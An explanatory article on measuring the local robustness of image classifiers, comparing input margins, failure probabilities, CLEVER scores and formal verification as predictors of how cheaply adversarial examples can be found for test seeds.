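# Local robustness around an input as a predictor of how cheaply adversarial examples can be found

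## What local robustness is and why it affects the cost of an attack

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for an image. A neural-network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the largest logit. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice can make such a classifier pick the wrong class. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that its true class stays the same but the classifier's prediction changes.

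Some inputs resist such changes far better than others, even on the same network. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) altered street photographs until a pedestrian detector missed at least one person. For some photographs, this took only a few optimization steps. The hardest took more than a hundred, and for a few, the attack still had not succeeded after 500. Local robustness is how well a prediction holds up under small changes to one input, as opposed to the average over a test set.

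Local robustness matters to testers because computing time is limited. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out that a search for adversarial examples finds the most in regions where they are common, but nobody knows where those regions are before searching. They therefore use a robustness indicator, a quantity that correlates strongly with the robustness of an input's surroundings and that a tester can compute without attacking the input. How much computing time an indicator can save depends on how closely an attack's running time is related to local robustness, and "local robustness" has two meanings that can differ greatly.

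### Seeds, limits and attacks

A tester or attacker searches around an unmodified input, called the seed. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and so how far a changed input lies from its seed. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation limit, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm, and the inputs within that limit form a ball around the seed.

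Epsilon has to be small enough that nothing in the ball belongs to another class. Huang and colleagues rely on the observation that, in real image datasets, images with different true classes are at least 2r apart, where r depends on the dataset. A common epsilon for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

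The usual way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. PGD works on the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less weight to the true class. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in pixel space in which it rises fastest, moves the image a short way along it, and pulls the result back into the ball if it has strayed outside:

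xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size, Π projects the result back into the ball, and the sign function keeps only whether each pixel value should go up or down, which suits the L∞ norm. Attackers often run PGD several times from random points in the ball. Adversarial training trains the network on the examples PGD finds, which makes it better at resisting them.

PGD needs the network's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see inside the model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and has to estimate gradients from many queries, train a substitute model, or use a method that needs no gradients. Attack cost can therefore be measured in several ways. Xu and colleagues count optimization steps, running time or queries, depending on the attack, and define an input's difficulty as its expected cost over a family of attacks.

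### Distance to the nearest error, and the share of errors

Local robustness can mean the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls this distance the input margin, while other authors call it the robust radius or minimum distortion. The ball of radius ε around the input contains an adversarial example if the margin is smaller than ε, and none if it is larger. Exact verification can compute the margin for small networks, but computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks in general. An attack gives only an upper bound, since there might be a closer error than the one it found.

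The other meaning is a proportion. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, draw random inputs X from a stated distribution p around the seed and ask how often the classifier gets them wrong. Let s(x) be the largest wrong-class logit minus the logit of the seed's class, so that s(x) is zero or more exactly when a wrong class has caught up. The failure probability is then

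P( s(X) ≥ 0 ), with X drawn from p.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same definition. Huang and colleagues measure local robustness by its complement, the probability of a correct prediction, so two papers can both report "local robustness" and mean different quantities. Webb and colleagues rightly object that the distance to the nearest adversarial example gives little information about how common such examples are, but the share of errors gives just as little information about that distance.

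*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same networks against both random changes and adversarial attacks. One was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. When correctly classified images were given uniformly random changes of size up to 0.03, the prediction stayed correct 97.64% of the time. For about nine in ten of those images, the failure probability was 1% or less. Yet the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 0.0%, which shows that a network can withstand almost all random changes and still have an adversarial example near every image. Adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy under random changes by only two points, to 99.63%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.34%.

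*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) places the two notions on one scale that runs from average-case to worst-case performance. The choice between them still matters for predicting how much work an attack takes, because a gradient attack has to cover the distance to an adversarial example, while a random search depends on the proportion of nearby inputs that are adversarial.

### The margin of a linear classifier

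In a linear classifier the margin has an exact formula. Call the predicted class c and some rival class j, and let g be the gap between their logits. The prediction switches to j when g reaches zero. Because the logits are linear, a change δ to the input alters the gap by w · δ, where w is the gradient of the gap and is the same everywhere. An attacker has to make w · δ equal to −g. The product w · δ can never exceed the length of w times the length of δ, and it reaches that value only when the two are parallel. So the shortest sufficient change points straight against w, and its length is

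input margin (L2) = g / ‖w‖₂.

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derive this for two classes and then for many, where the margin is the smallest such ratio over all rival classes.

An input can have a larger logit gap than another and still be more fragile. For example, an input with a gap of 2 and a gradient of norm 5 has a margin of 0.4, while one with a gap of 1 and a gradient of norm 1 has a margin of 1. The gradients can differ because a neural network's gradient varies from input to input. In a strictly linear model, they could differ only if the inputs involved different pairs of classes. The nearest boundary may also belong to a class other than the runner-up. If a third-placed class trails the first input's winner by 3 with a gradient of norm 10, its boundary is 0.3 away, closer than the runner-up's at 0.4.

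The logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, ranks inputs by fragility only when gradient norms are roughly equal or happen to vary with the gap. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent when its logit margins rank inputs in the same order as its input margins, the distances from inputs to the decision boundary.

For L∞ changes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the gap by the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its components) instead of its L2 norm, because the attacker may move every pixel value by the full amount at once. If the first input's gradient, with an L2 norm of 5, is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its L1 norm is about 277. The L∞ margin is then 2/277, or 0.0072, which is slightly less than two of the 255 colour levels and well below the customary limit of 8/255.

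### From distance to steps

If an attack starts at the seed and each step has length α, then after T steps it has travelled at most Tα, and pulling it back towards the seed only shortens the trip. It cannot have reached an error before Tα equals the input margin. So

number of steps ≥ input margin / α.

With steps of 0.1, the first input above needs at least 4 steps and the second at least 10. With the L2 step size of 0.005 that Xu and colleagues chose, they need at least 80 and 200.

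This is a lower bound on the number of steps, and an attack takes longer if it follows an indirect path or increases the loss in a direction that never crosses a decision boundary. The bound may not hold for an attack with a random start, which may begin closer to an error. It also depends on the step size, which the attacker chooses. Doubling the step size halves the bound for every input. Such a change affects the order of the inputs less than it affects the step counts, unless the steps become so long that one or two are enough for every input.

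The floor also helps in interpreting the strongest correlation in this area. Xu and colleagues estimated the distance to the boundary for their street photographs before attacking, then compared it with the step at which PGD first succeeded. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.975 on one dataset and 0.922 on another. These results are impressive for an estimate of distance, but a bit less surprising as evidence about how much computation an attack needs, because the attack moves 0.005 at a time and its step count is therefore close to a measure of distance.

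### Why random noise misses what gradients find

Suppose the boundary near a seed is flat and lies at distance d, and a tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the noise's component towards the boundary affects whether the noisy copy crosses it, and that component is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The copy crosses when this component exceeds d, so the failure probability is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

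If the boundary is at distance d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the failure probability is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A tester who samples at random then needs roughly 3.5 million tries per error on average, while a gradient attack with steps of 0.1 finds an error in five or six steps. Halving the distance to 0.25 halves the gradient attack's minimum number of steps, but it raises the failure probability more than 20,000-fold, to 0.6%.

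Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, solved the formula for the distance to the boundary. If a classifier with a flat boundary errs on a share μ of noisy copies, the boundary lies at distance d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image at the same σ lies 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far. Such copies rarely cross the boundary because the noise is spread over 3,072 dimensions, and very little of it lies in the direction of the nearest error.

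Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely real networks match the flat-boundary prediction. For test images from CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet dataset, they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1%, then used PGD to look for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1. Most results lay close to the flat-boundary line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than a flat boundary would imply from its noise level.

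So on these networks, in 2019, error rates under noise helped predict the distance to the nearest error. For a single image, the prediction can be far off. On one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at a chosen wrong class found an error at 0.189, and an attack free to pick any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A thin region of another class can come very close to a seed and still occupy too little volume for noise to hit it.

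The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that, when the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary is the most robust shape possible for a given error rate. The theorem bounds the distance to an error from a typical noisy copy, but a tester wants the distance from the seed.

Estimating a tiny failure probability by plain sampling takes a lot of computation, so Webb and colleagues instead use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. It draws a batch of random inputs and keeps the fraction closest to misclassification as measured by s(x), which sets a threshold. It then duplicates these inputs to refill the batch, moves them by small random steps that stay within the threshold, and repeats until the threshold reaches zero. The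 product of the fractions kept estimates the probability. If each round keeps the closest tenth, the 3-in-10-million case takes seven rounds. The method needs only the network's outputs and produces adversarial examples as a by-product, so it is closer to an attack than to a quick forecast of one.

### A lower bound on the margin, and CLEVER

In a neural network the gradient of the gap changes between the seed and the boundary, so the linear formula is only an estimate. It turns into a guarantee if the gradient at the seed gives way to the steepest gradient anywhere in the ball. That largest gradient norm is the local Lipschitz constant, L: the gap cannot fall by more than L per unit of distance. Starting from g, it cannot reach zero before distance g/L. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture the gap as a curve confined to a double cone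 whose sides have slope ±L. With a ball of radius R and every rival class j taken into account,

input margin ≥ the smaller of R and minⱼ gⱼ / Lⱼ.

The first input above, with a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 5, had an estimated margin of 0.4. If the maximum gradient norm in the ball is 8, the guaranteed margin is 0.25.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, were the first to give lower bounds of this kind for individual inputs. A bound can also be computed from the network's global Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep the network can be anywhere. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the L2 version, which is the logit margin divided by √2 times that constant. But because the constant is the same for every input, this bound ranks inputs exactly as their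 logit margins do, and Weng and colleagues note that global constants often make the bound very loose.

L is hard to find because it is a maximum over a ball with thousands of dimensions. Weng and colleagues estimate it to compute a score they named CLEVER. Their procedure draws 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the gradient norm of the gap at each, and records the largest. It does this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, such batch maxima can follow only a few families of distribution, and one of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. The procedure fits a reverse Weibull to the 500 maxima, takes its upper end as L, and divides the gap by L to get the score.

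The CLEVER scores were mostly smaller than the distances at which attacks found adversarial examples, as estimates of a lower bound should be. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average score in the L2 norm was 0.072, while the average distance found by the Carlini and Wagner attack, then among the strongest, was 0.195. But some scores were larger than the distance to an actual adversarial example, so they were not valid lower bounds. With the least likely class as the target, this happened for 4% of images on two ImageNet networks and for 25% on a third, Inception-v3. On one small CIFAR-10 network, with the runner-up class as the target, even the average score (0.599) was more than double the average attack distance (0.262).

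Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a counterexample to CLEVER, which estimates robustness from sampled gradients. His example puts a staircase function in front of any fragile network to round each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network is as fragile as before, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow then replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. These satisfy the assumption, but random sampling still almost never lands on one.

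In their reply to Goodfellow, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) combined the score with a technique that replaces a staircase function with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. This fixes the problem only if the tester knows the network contains a staircase, so it does not address Goodfellow's complaint that CLEVER fails without warning.

Calculating CLEVER scores to choose where to attack took far more computation than the attack itself. In the original settings, CLEVER takes 512,000 gradient computations for each seed and rival class, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack ran for 1,000 iterations on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

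### When cost and distance separate

Curvature is the mildest cause. Xu and colleagues correct the linear estimate for it with one gradient and one further derivative computation per detected person. If b is the gradient norm and κ the curvature of the gap along the steepest downhill direction, their estimate, which they call Quad-CLEVER, is

distance ≈ 2g / ( b + √(b² − 2κg) ).

With g = 2 and b = 5, zero curvature again gives a distance of 0.4. The distance grows to 0.5 if the slope flattens on the way down (κ = 4) and shrinks to 0.33 if it steepens (κ = −6). Above κ = 6.25 the square root has no real value, because the approximated gap reaches its minimum while still above zero. The steepest direction then never reaches the boundary, so an attack has to change direction, and no straight-line distance measures the computation this takes.

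Misleading gradients are a more serious problem. Goodfellow's staircase defeats PGD as thoroughly as it defeats CLEVER, because PGD cannot move where the gradient is zero. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as the condition in which a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, and stresses that the examples still exist. A masked network can have a tiny input margin and still resist one attack however long it runs, while another attack that avoids the mask succeeds with modest computation. Inferring robustness from a failed gradient attack is therefore the same mistake as inferring it from a small gradient norm.

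An attack can also find a larger change than necessary. The fast gradient sign method takes a single gradient step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with their DeepFool method, which repeatedly applies the linear formula and moves the input until the prediction changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes were about a fifth as large on average, but each took 1.1 seconds to find instead of 0.18. Some of the difference in size arises because the changes were measured in L2, while the fast gradient sign method was built for L∞. DeepFool doesn't always find the smallest change either. The smallest change must meet the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that DeepFool's changes often do not.

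Attacks also differ in their objectives. When Xu and colleagues replaced PGD with TOG, an attack designed for object detectors, the rank correlation between estimated distance and number of steps fell from 0.975 to 0.607 on the same dataset. They attribute the drop to TOG's objective, which works on several overlapping detections at once. An indicator can therefore predict very well how many steps one attack needs but only moderately well how many another needs, even on the same photographs and detector.

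Finally, the effort needed to attack different inputs must vary enough to be worth predicting. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that input margins may mean little on networks whose robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under attack) is zero, since every input lies close to a boundary. Mądry and colleagues saw PGD's loss level off after a few steps. Xu and colleagues attacked a detector that also had no adversarial training, and the attacks took from one step to several hundred, but only because each step was so short. At the usual perturbation limits and step sizes, effort varies most on adversarially trained networks, where some seeds have an adversarial example within the limit and others have none.

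## Formal verification: measuring robustness input by input

CLEVER can greatly overestimate an input's robustness, and the error can't be detected from the score alone. Formal verification instead proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of the seed. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used such proofs to measure robustness one image at a time on about 40 networks. Their measure, the critical epsilon, is the largest perturbation limit at which a verifier proves that the prediction stays correct. With unlimited computing time, it would equal the input margin in the L∞ norm.

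### How a verifier reaches a proof

A verifier receives a network, a seed and a limit ε. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formulates verification as maximizing the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit over the ball of radius ε around the seed. If the maximum is below zero, no input in the ball changes the prediction.

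The maximum is hard to find because of the network's ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The verifier first computes the range of values each neuron can receive as the input varies within the ball. A neuron whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative acts as a linear function, which is easy to bound. If the range includes both signs, the verifier substitutes a looser linear approximation that covers every value the neuron could output. This gives an upper bound on the difference between the logits. A bound below zero proves robustness, but a bound above zero is inconclusive because the approximation is loose and the true maximum may still be below zero.

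An incomplete verifier stops there and returns "unknown". A complete verifier picks a neuron whose range includes both signs, splits the problem into a positive and a negative case, and computes a tighter ceiling for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real adversarial example, so with enough time it always reaches an answer. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a deliberately simple tool with no splitting proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 with splitting, but it also had a graphics processor, which the simple tool lacked.

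Splitting n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the worst-case computation required by complete methods grows exponentially with network size. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that adding random noise to a network's weights does not remove this problem.

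### Closing in on the critical epsilon

Each verifier call checks robustness at only one value of ε, so Bosman and colleagues called the verifier repeatedly with values from a grid. In their main experiment, the grid had 200 values, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They ran two calls at a time, at values that split the remaining range into thirds.

Suppose the first two calls test 0.133 and 0.267. If the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.133, that example also lies within 0.267, so the program cancels the second call. The next two calls test 0.045 and 0.089. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.045 and finds an adversarial example at 0.089, the search continues between those values. After a few more rounds, the verifier might prove robustness at 0.061 and find an adversarial example at 0.063, and the program then records 0.061 as the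 critical epsilon. Each image took about 12 calls on average.

The proof rules out errors within 0.061 of the input, so 0.061 is a lower bound on the input margin. The adversarial example at 0.063 gives an upper bound. An attack can only give an upper bound, and only if it succeeds.

A call that runs out of time or memory is inconclusive. If the calls at 0.061 and 0.063 had both timed out, the search might have ended with a proof at 0.059 and an adversarial example at 0.065. Bosman and colleagues would then record 0.059, with a verification gap of 0.006 instead of the minimum 0.002. A low recorded value can therefore result from a slow verifier as well as from a fragile input.

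Time-outs also make whole networks harder to compare. Ladner and colleagues give results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier proved 66.0% of test images robust on the narrower network and timed out on 6.6%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. On the wider network it proved 60.3% robust and timed out on 14.3%, which gives a range of 60.3% to 74.6%, so either network could be the more robust one.

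### How much robustness varies between inputs

The main experiment used 12 fully connected networks, with between 42,000 and 2.9 million parameters, given ordinary training on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each network, Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those it misclassified, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. They used the complete verifier BaB, with a limit of one hour of processor time per call. Time-outs and other failures widened the final bracket in only 61 cases, so the measurements are close to exact.

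On a nine-layer network called relu_9_200, the least robust training image had a critical epsilon of 0.003, less than one grey level on a 255-level scale. The mean was 0.072, which is about 18 grey levels and 24 times the minimum. The mean was only about three times the minimum on the network called net (0.042 against 0.013), but 72 times the minimum on net_256x4 (0.072 against 0.001).

A minimum depends on a single image, so the standard deviation is a steadier measure of the spread. On relu_9_200 it was 0.038. If the values follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the middle 90% of values run from about 0.028 to 0.144, a fivefold range. The same calculation gives a range of nearly fourfold on net_256x2 and nearly ninefold on nn, the network with the lowest median. An attack on relu_9_200 that starts at the seed and changes each pixel by at most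 0.01 per step would need at least 3 steps at the lower end of the range and at least 15 at the upper end.

The log-normal shape is a reasonable approximation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the measured distribution with a theoretical one, did not reject it for 11 of the 12 networks, but with only about 100 images per network the test can miss small departures. When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 more images on five of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. They attributed this to the test being too strict on large samples and on values confined to a grid. The grid may well have affected the result, but a larger sample also makes real departures easier to detect. J. Liu and colleagues, who in 2023 used verified radii to screen inputs at run time, had reported roughly normal distributions for some networks.

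The robustness of a network's weakest images is a poor guide to the robustness of its typical ones. At ε = 0.012, net was robust on 100% of the training images it had classified correctly, and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04, net was robust on only 49%, and relu_4_1024 on 66%. The ranking of images by critical epsilon also differed between networks. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and was as low as 0.13 for one pair.

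For a given network, the robustness distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, but the mean was lower on test images for ten of the twelve networks, by up to about a tenth, and equal for the other two. Since all the networks were evaluated on the same 200 images, the test images may have been slightly harder. Bosman and colleagues did not compare classes, and 100 images, or about ten per digit, would have been too few to do so reliably.

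### Adversarial training and harder datasets

Adversarial training raised the critical epsilons considerably and usually made them harder to measure. The table gives results for test images from MNIST and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. An unresolved call here is one that ended in a time-out or memory error at an epsilon between the largest proved robust and the smallest at which an adversarial example was found.

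| Network | Training | Mean critical epsilon | Images with unresolved calls | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (nn) | ordinary | 0.031 | 5% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, fully connected (nn) | PGD | 0.268 | 35% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional (convSmall) | ordinary | 0.138 | 76% | 0.012 |
| MNIST, convolutional (convSmall) | PGD | 0.159 | 98% | 0.037 |
| GTSRB, fully connected (7 layers) | ordinary | 0.007 | 63% | 0.010 |
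| GTSRB, fully connected (7 layers) | PGD | 0.015 | 85% | 0.029 |

In the last row, the average gap is almost twice the average lower bound, so the measurements barely distinguish a fragile traffic sign image from a robust one. For the convolutional and GTSRB networks, Bosman and colleagues switched to the faster α,β-CROWN on graphics processors, allowing an hour per call. DiffAI, however, which trains a network on approximations like those a verifier uses, cut the average time per image on convSmall from 2.7 hours to 0.8.

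The results were even worse on CIFAR-10, where the verifier could not determine whether the fully connected network was robust at any tested value of ε for 30% of test images after ordinary training and 62% after PGD training. Bosman and colleagues excluded all the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis. Hardware explains part of the verifier's failure. The CIFAR-10 runs used graphics cards with only 11 gigabytes of memory and produced more than 100,000 errors, compared with 871 time-outs.

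### Slow calls near the critical epsilon

How long a call takes depends partly on how near ε is to the critical value. Well above it, an attack such as PGD usually finds an adversarial example quickly. Well below it, even loose bounds are enough for a proof. Just below it, no adversarial example exists, but somewhere in the ball the correct class barely outscores another, so the verifier needs very tight bounds and many splits. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds hard test cases by computing a network's exact margin at an input and setting ε slightly below it.

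The measurements fit this account, though they are indirect. Bosman and colleagues attribute the many time-outs on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 to calls close to the critical value. Their MNIST results suggest that the slow region can be narrow. On the network nn, adversarially trained with the fast gradient sign method, 209 calls timed out, yet the largest ε proved robust and the smallest ε with an adversarial example were only 0.003 apart on average, in a search range of 0.4. The size of the ball cannot be the only cause of the time-outs, because calls with a larger ε did finish. But a binary search makes most of its calls near the critical value, so some time-outs would cluster there even if those calls were no more likely to time out. The study also does not report running time by distance from the critical value.

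Two other studies varied ε or the network. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that may change only a few pixels, verified 98.8% of candidate images when the limit was four pixels and 86.6% when it was five. Raising the limit enlarges the search and brings the limit closer to the critical value, so either or both could explain the drop. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) found that, at the same ε and therefore the same ball size, verification was faster on networks trained to be more robust, whose critical values were presumably further above ε. Adversarial training probably slowed Bosman and colleagues' search because their search always moves up to the critical value, wherever that lies.

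Verification time is a poor proxy for the effort needed to find an adversarial example, because a verifier call at a fixed ε can finish quickly whether the input is very fragile or very robust. A slow call suggests only that the input's robustness margin is close to ε.

### How large a network can be

At the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Many of these involved tiny networks, and its results on image classifiers were more mixed:

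| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is a bad guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 set is small, and some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers were much harder, even though they had only two or three layers and ε was 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the other three sets and removed images that quick bounds could verify, so the shares understate how many ordinary images a verifier can handle.

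Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. False proofs cannot be detected on that set, because its designers had removed the images on which PGD found an adversarial example. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. Troxell and colleagues found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers, so the reliability of a formal proof depends on the software that produced it.

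Some of the computation is avoidable. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) verifies similar inputs in groups. Bosman, Liu and colleagues start the solver from its work on an earlier, related problem, which shortened most runs. They tested this with an open-source solver that they do not consider state of the art, so the time saved with a leading verifier may differ.

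These savings are relative to a very long running time. Even on the 12 small MNIST networks, finding one critical epsilon took about 3.5 hours of processor time on average. At that rate, measuring all 10,000 MNIST test images for one network would take a single processor core four years. Measuring a sample of 100 images is practical and gives a fair estimate of how many inputs are fragile, but it does not identify which of the other 9,900 are fragile. To choose seeds, a tester needs an indicator that takes a fraction of a second per input, such as the logit margin, which can also pick out the few inputs worth verifying.

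## Choosing test seeds from gradients and output distances

Running a network once on an image takes a small fraction of a second and gives a probability for every class. *PEACEPACT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used these probabilities to decide which images to alter first. The idea came from two handwritten fours. LeNet-5, a small image network, gave the first picture a 95% probability of being a four and no other digit more than 3%. It gave the second 81%, with 18% for a two. Li and colleagues made 50 copies of each picture and inverted a random block of 2 × 2 pixels in every copy. The network misread five copies of the first picture and eight of the second, usually mistaking the second for a two. The difference is small, but the network misread the second picture more often in all ten repetitions.

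### Ranking images by how nearly their classes tie

PeacePact, their method, sorts an image's class probabilities from largest to smallest, p₁ to pₙ, and adds up the gaps between neighbours, with less weight on gaps further down the list:

distance = (p₁ − p₂)/1 + (p₂ − p₃)/2 + … + (pₙ₋₁ − pₙ)/(n − 1)

The first four has a distance of 0.93 and the second 0.72. The gap between the top two classes accounts for most of each distance (0.92 and 0.63), so ranking by that gap alone would give a similar order. A tester starts with the smallest distances. The method needs no gradients. It also needs no true labels, because any change of prediction counts as a success.

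Li and colleagues trained one small convolutional network on each of four datasets, including Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (small colour images in 100 classes). They altered each image 100 times, again in random 2 × 2 blocks, and fitted a curve relating the share of successful alterations to the distance x. They then took 1,000 images and counted how many they had to try before one produced an adversarial example.

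| Dataset | Fitted share of successes | Images tried, PeacePact order | Images tried, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.49 · e^(−90.37x) | 9.99 | 908.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.47 · e^(−13.27x) | 1.83 | 488.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 · e^(−20.76x) | 1.94 | 609.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.43 · e^(−8.52x) | 1.54 | 287.74 |

The curves fit closely, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98, and they are steep. On MNIST, the share of alterations that succeed halves with every additional 0.008 of distance, and at a distance of 0.05 only about one in 190 succeeds. The same curve implies that the second handwritten four, at a distance of 0.72, should almost never fail, but 8 of its 50 copies did. The four was tested on a different network with a slightly different alteration, so the curve probably doesn't apply across set-ups.

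The counts in the last column are hard to believe. If k of 1,000 images are vulnerable, the first of them comes at position 1,001/(k + 1) on average in a random order, which is at most 500.5, when only one image is vulnerable. An average of 609 over ten runs could be bad luck, but an average of 909 is very unlikely to be. Elsewhere in the paper the MNIST counts are 7.13 and 144.82, and the second would fit about six vulnerable images in a thousand. The ranking very likely saves many tries, but the reported savings of about 99% are unreliable.

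Because the alterations were random, the success rate here is a kind of failure probability, the share of nearby inputs that the network gets wrong. It doesn't directly measure how many steps a gradient attack would need.

### The paradox of looking for weak regions

Huang and colleagues proposed Hierarchical Distribution-Aware testing in 2022 and revised it in 2023. It selects seeds that are both fragile and typical of the data a network will receive in use. It uses one distribution over image features to guide the choice of seeds, and another over small pixel changes around a seed to guide the search for changes that people will not notice.

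A tester would like to search the balls with the highest failure probability, but estimating this probability usually means sampling each ball for adversarial examples, which uses up the budget the tester was trying to save. Huang and colleagues call this a paradox. They avoid it by predicting robustness from the seed alone, which leaves the whole budget for the search.

Predicting which seeds are vulnerable also takes computation. Computing one gradient for each of 10,000 candidate images takes as many gradient computations as running 100 steps of PGD on 100 seeds. If a tester wants 100 adversarial examples and has an attack that nearly always works, screening the candidates could double the total computation. Screening is much easier to justify when the search method is slow or often fails.

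### The gradient score and the separation score

Huang and colleagues' prediction loss J corresponds to the s(x) of Webb and colleagues, the largest wrong-class output minus the output for the true class. Their gradient score is the largest component, in absolute value, of the gradient of J at the seed x:

S_grad = ‖∇ₓJ‖∞

A high score means that some pixel value has a strong effect on the loss, so the seed should be easier to attack. Computing the score requires access to the network's gradients.

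The separation score needs only outputs. It compares the seed's output vector f(x) with the output vectors of all data points x̂ that carry a different label, and keeps the smallest distance:

S_sep = min ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖∞, over all x̂ with another label

Suppose a network's outputs for cat, dog and truck are (4, 2, −1) on a cat picture and (2.5, 3.5, −1) on the most similar dog picture. The two vectors differ by 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the separation is 1.5. A *small* separation means high vulnerability, the opposite of the gradient score.

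For a linear classifier under L∞ changes, the input margin is the gap between the logits divided by the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its absolute components. The gradient score ignores the gap and uses the largest component instead of the sum. If one seed's gradient has a single component of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and another's has 3,072 components of 0.1, the gradient score rates the first seed as ten times more vulnerable. With equal gaps, however, the boundary is about 300 times closer to the second. Real gradients are less extreme, but the score still doesn't account for how widely they are spread across components.

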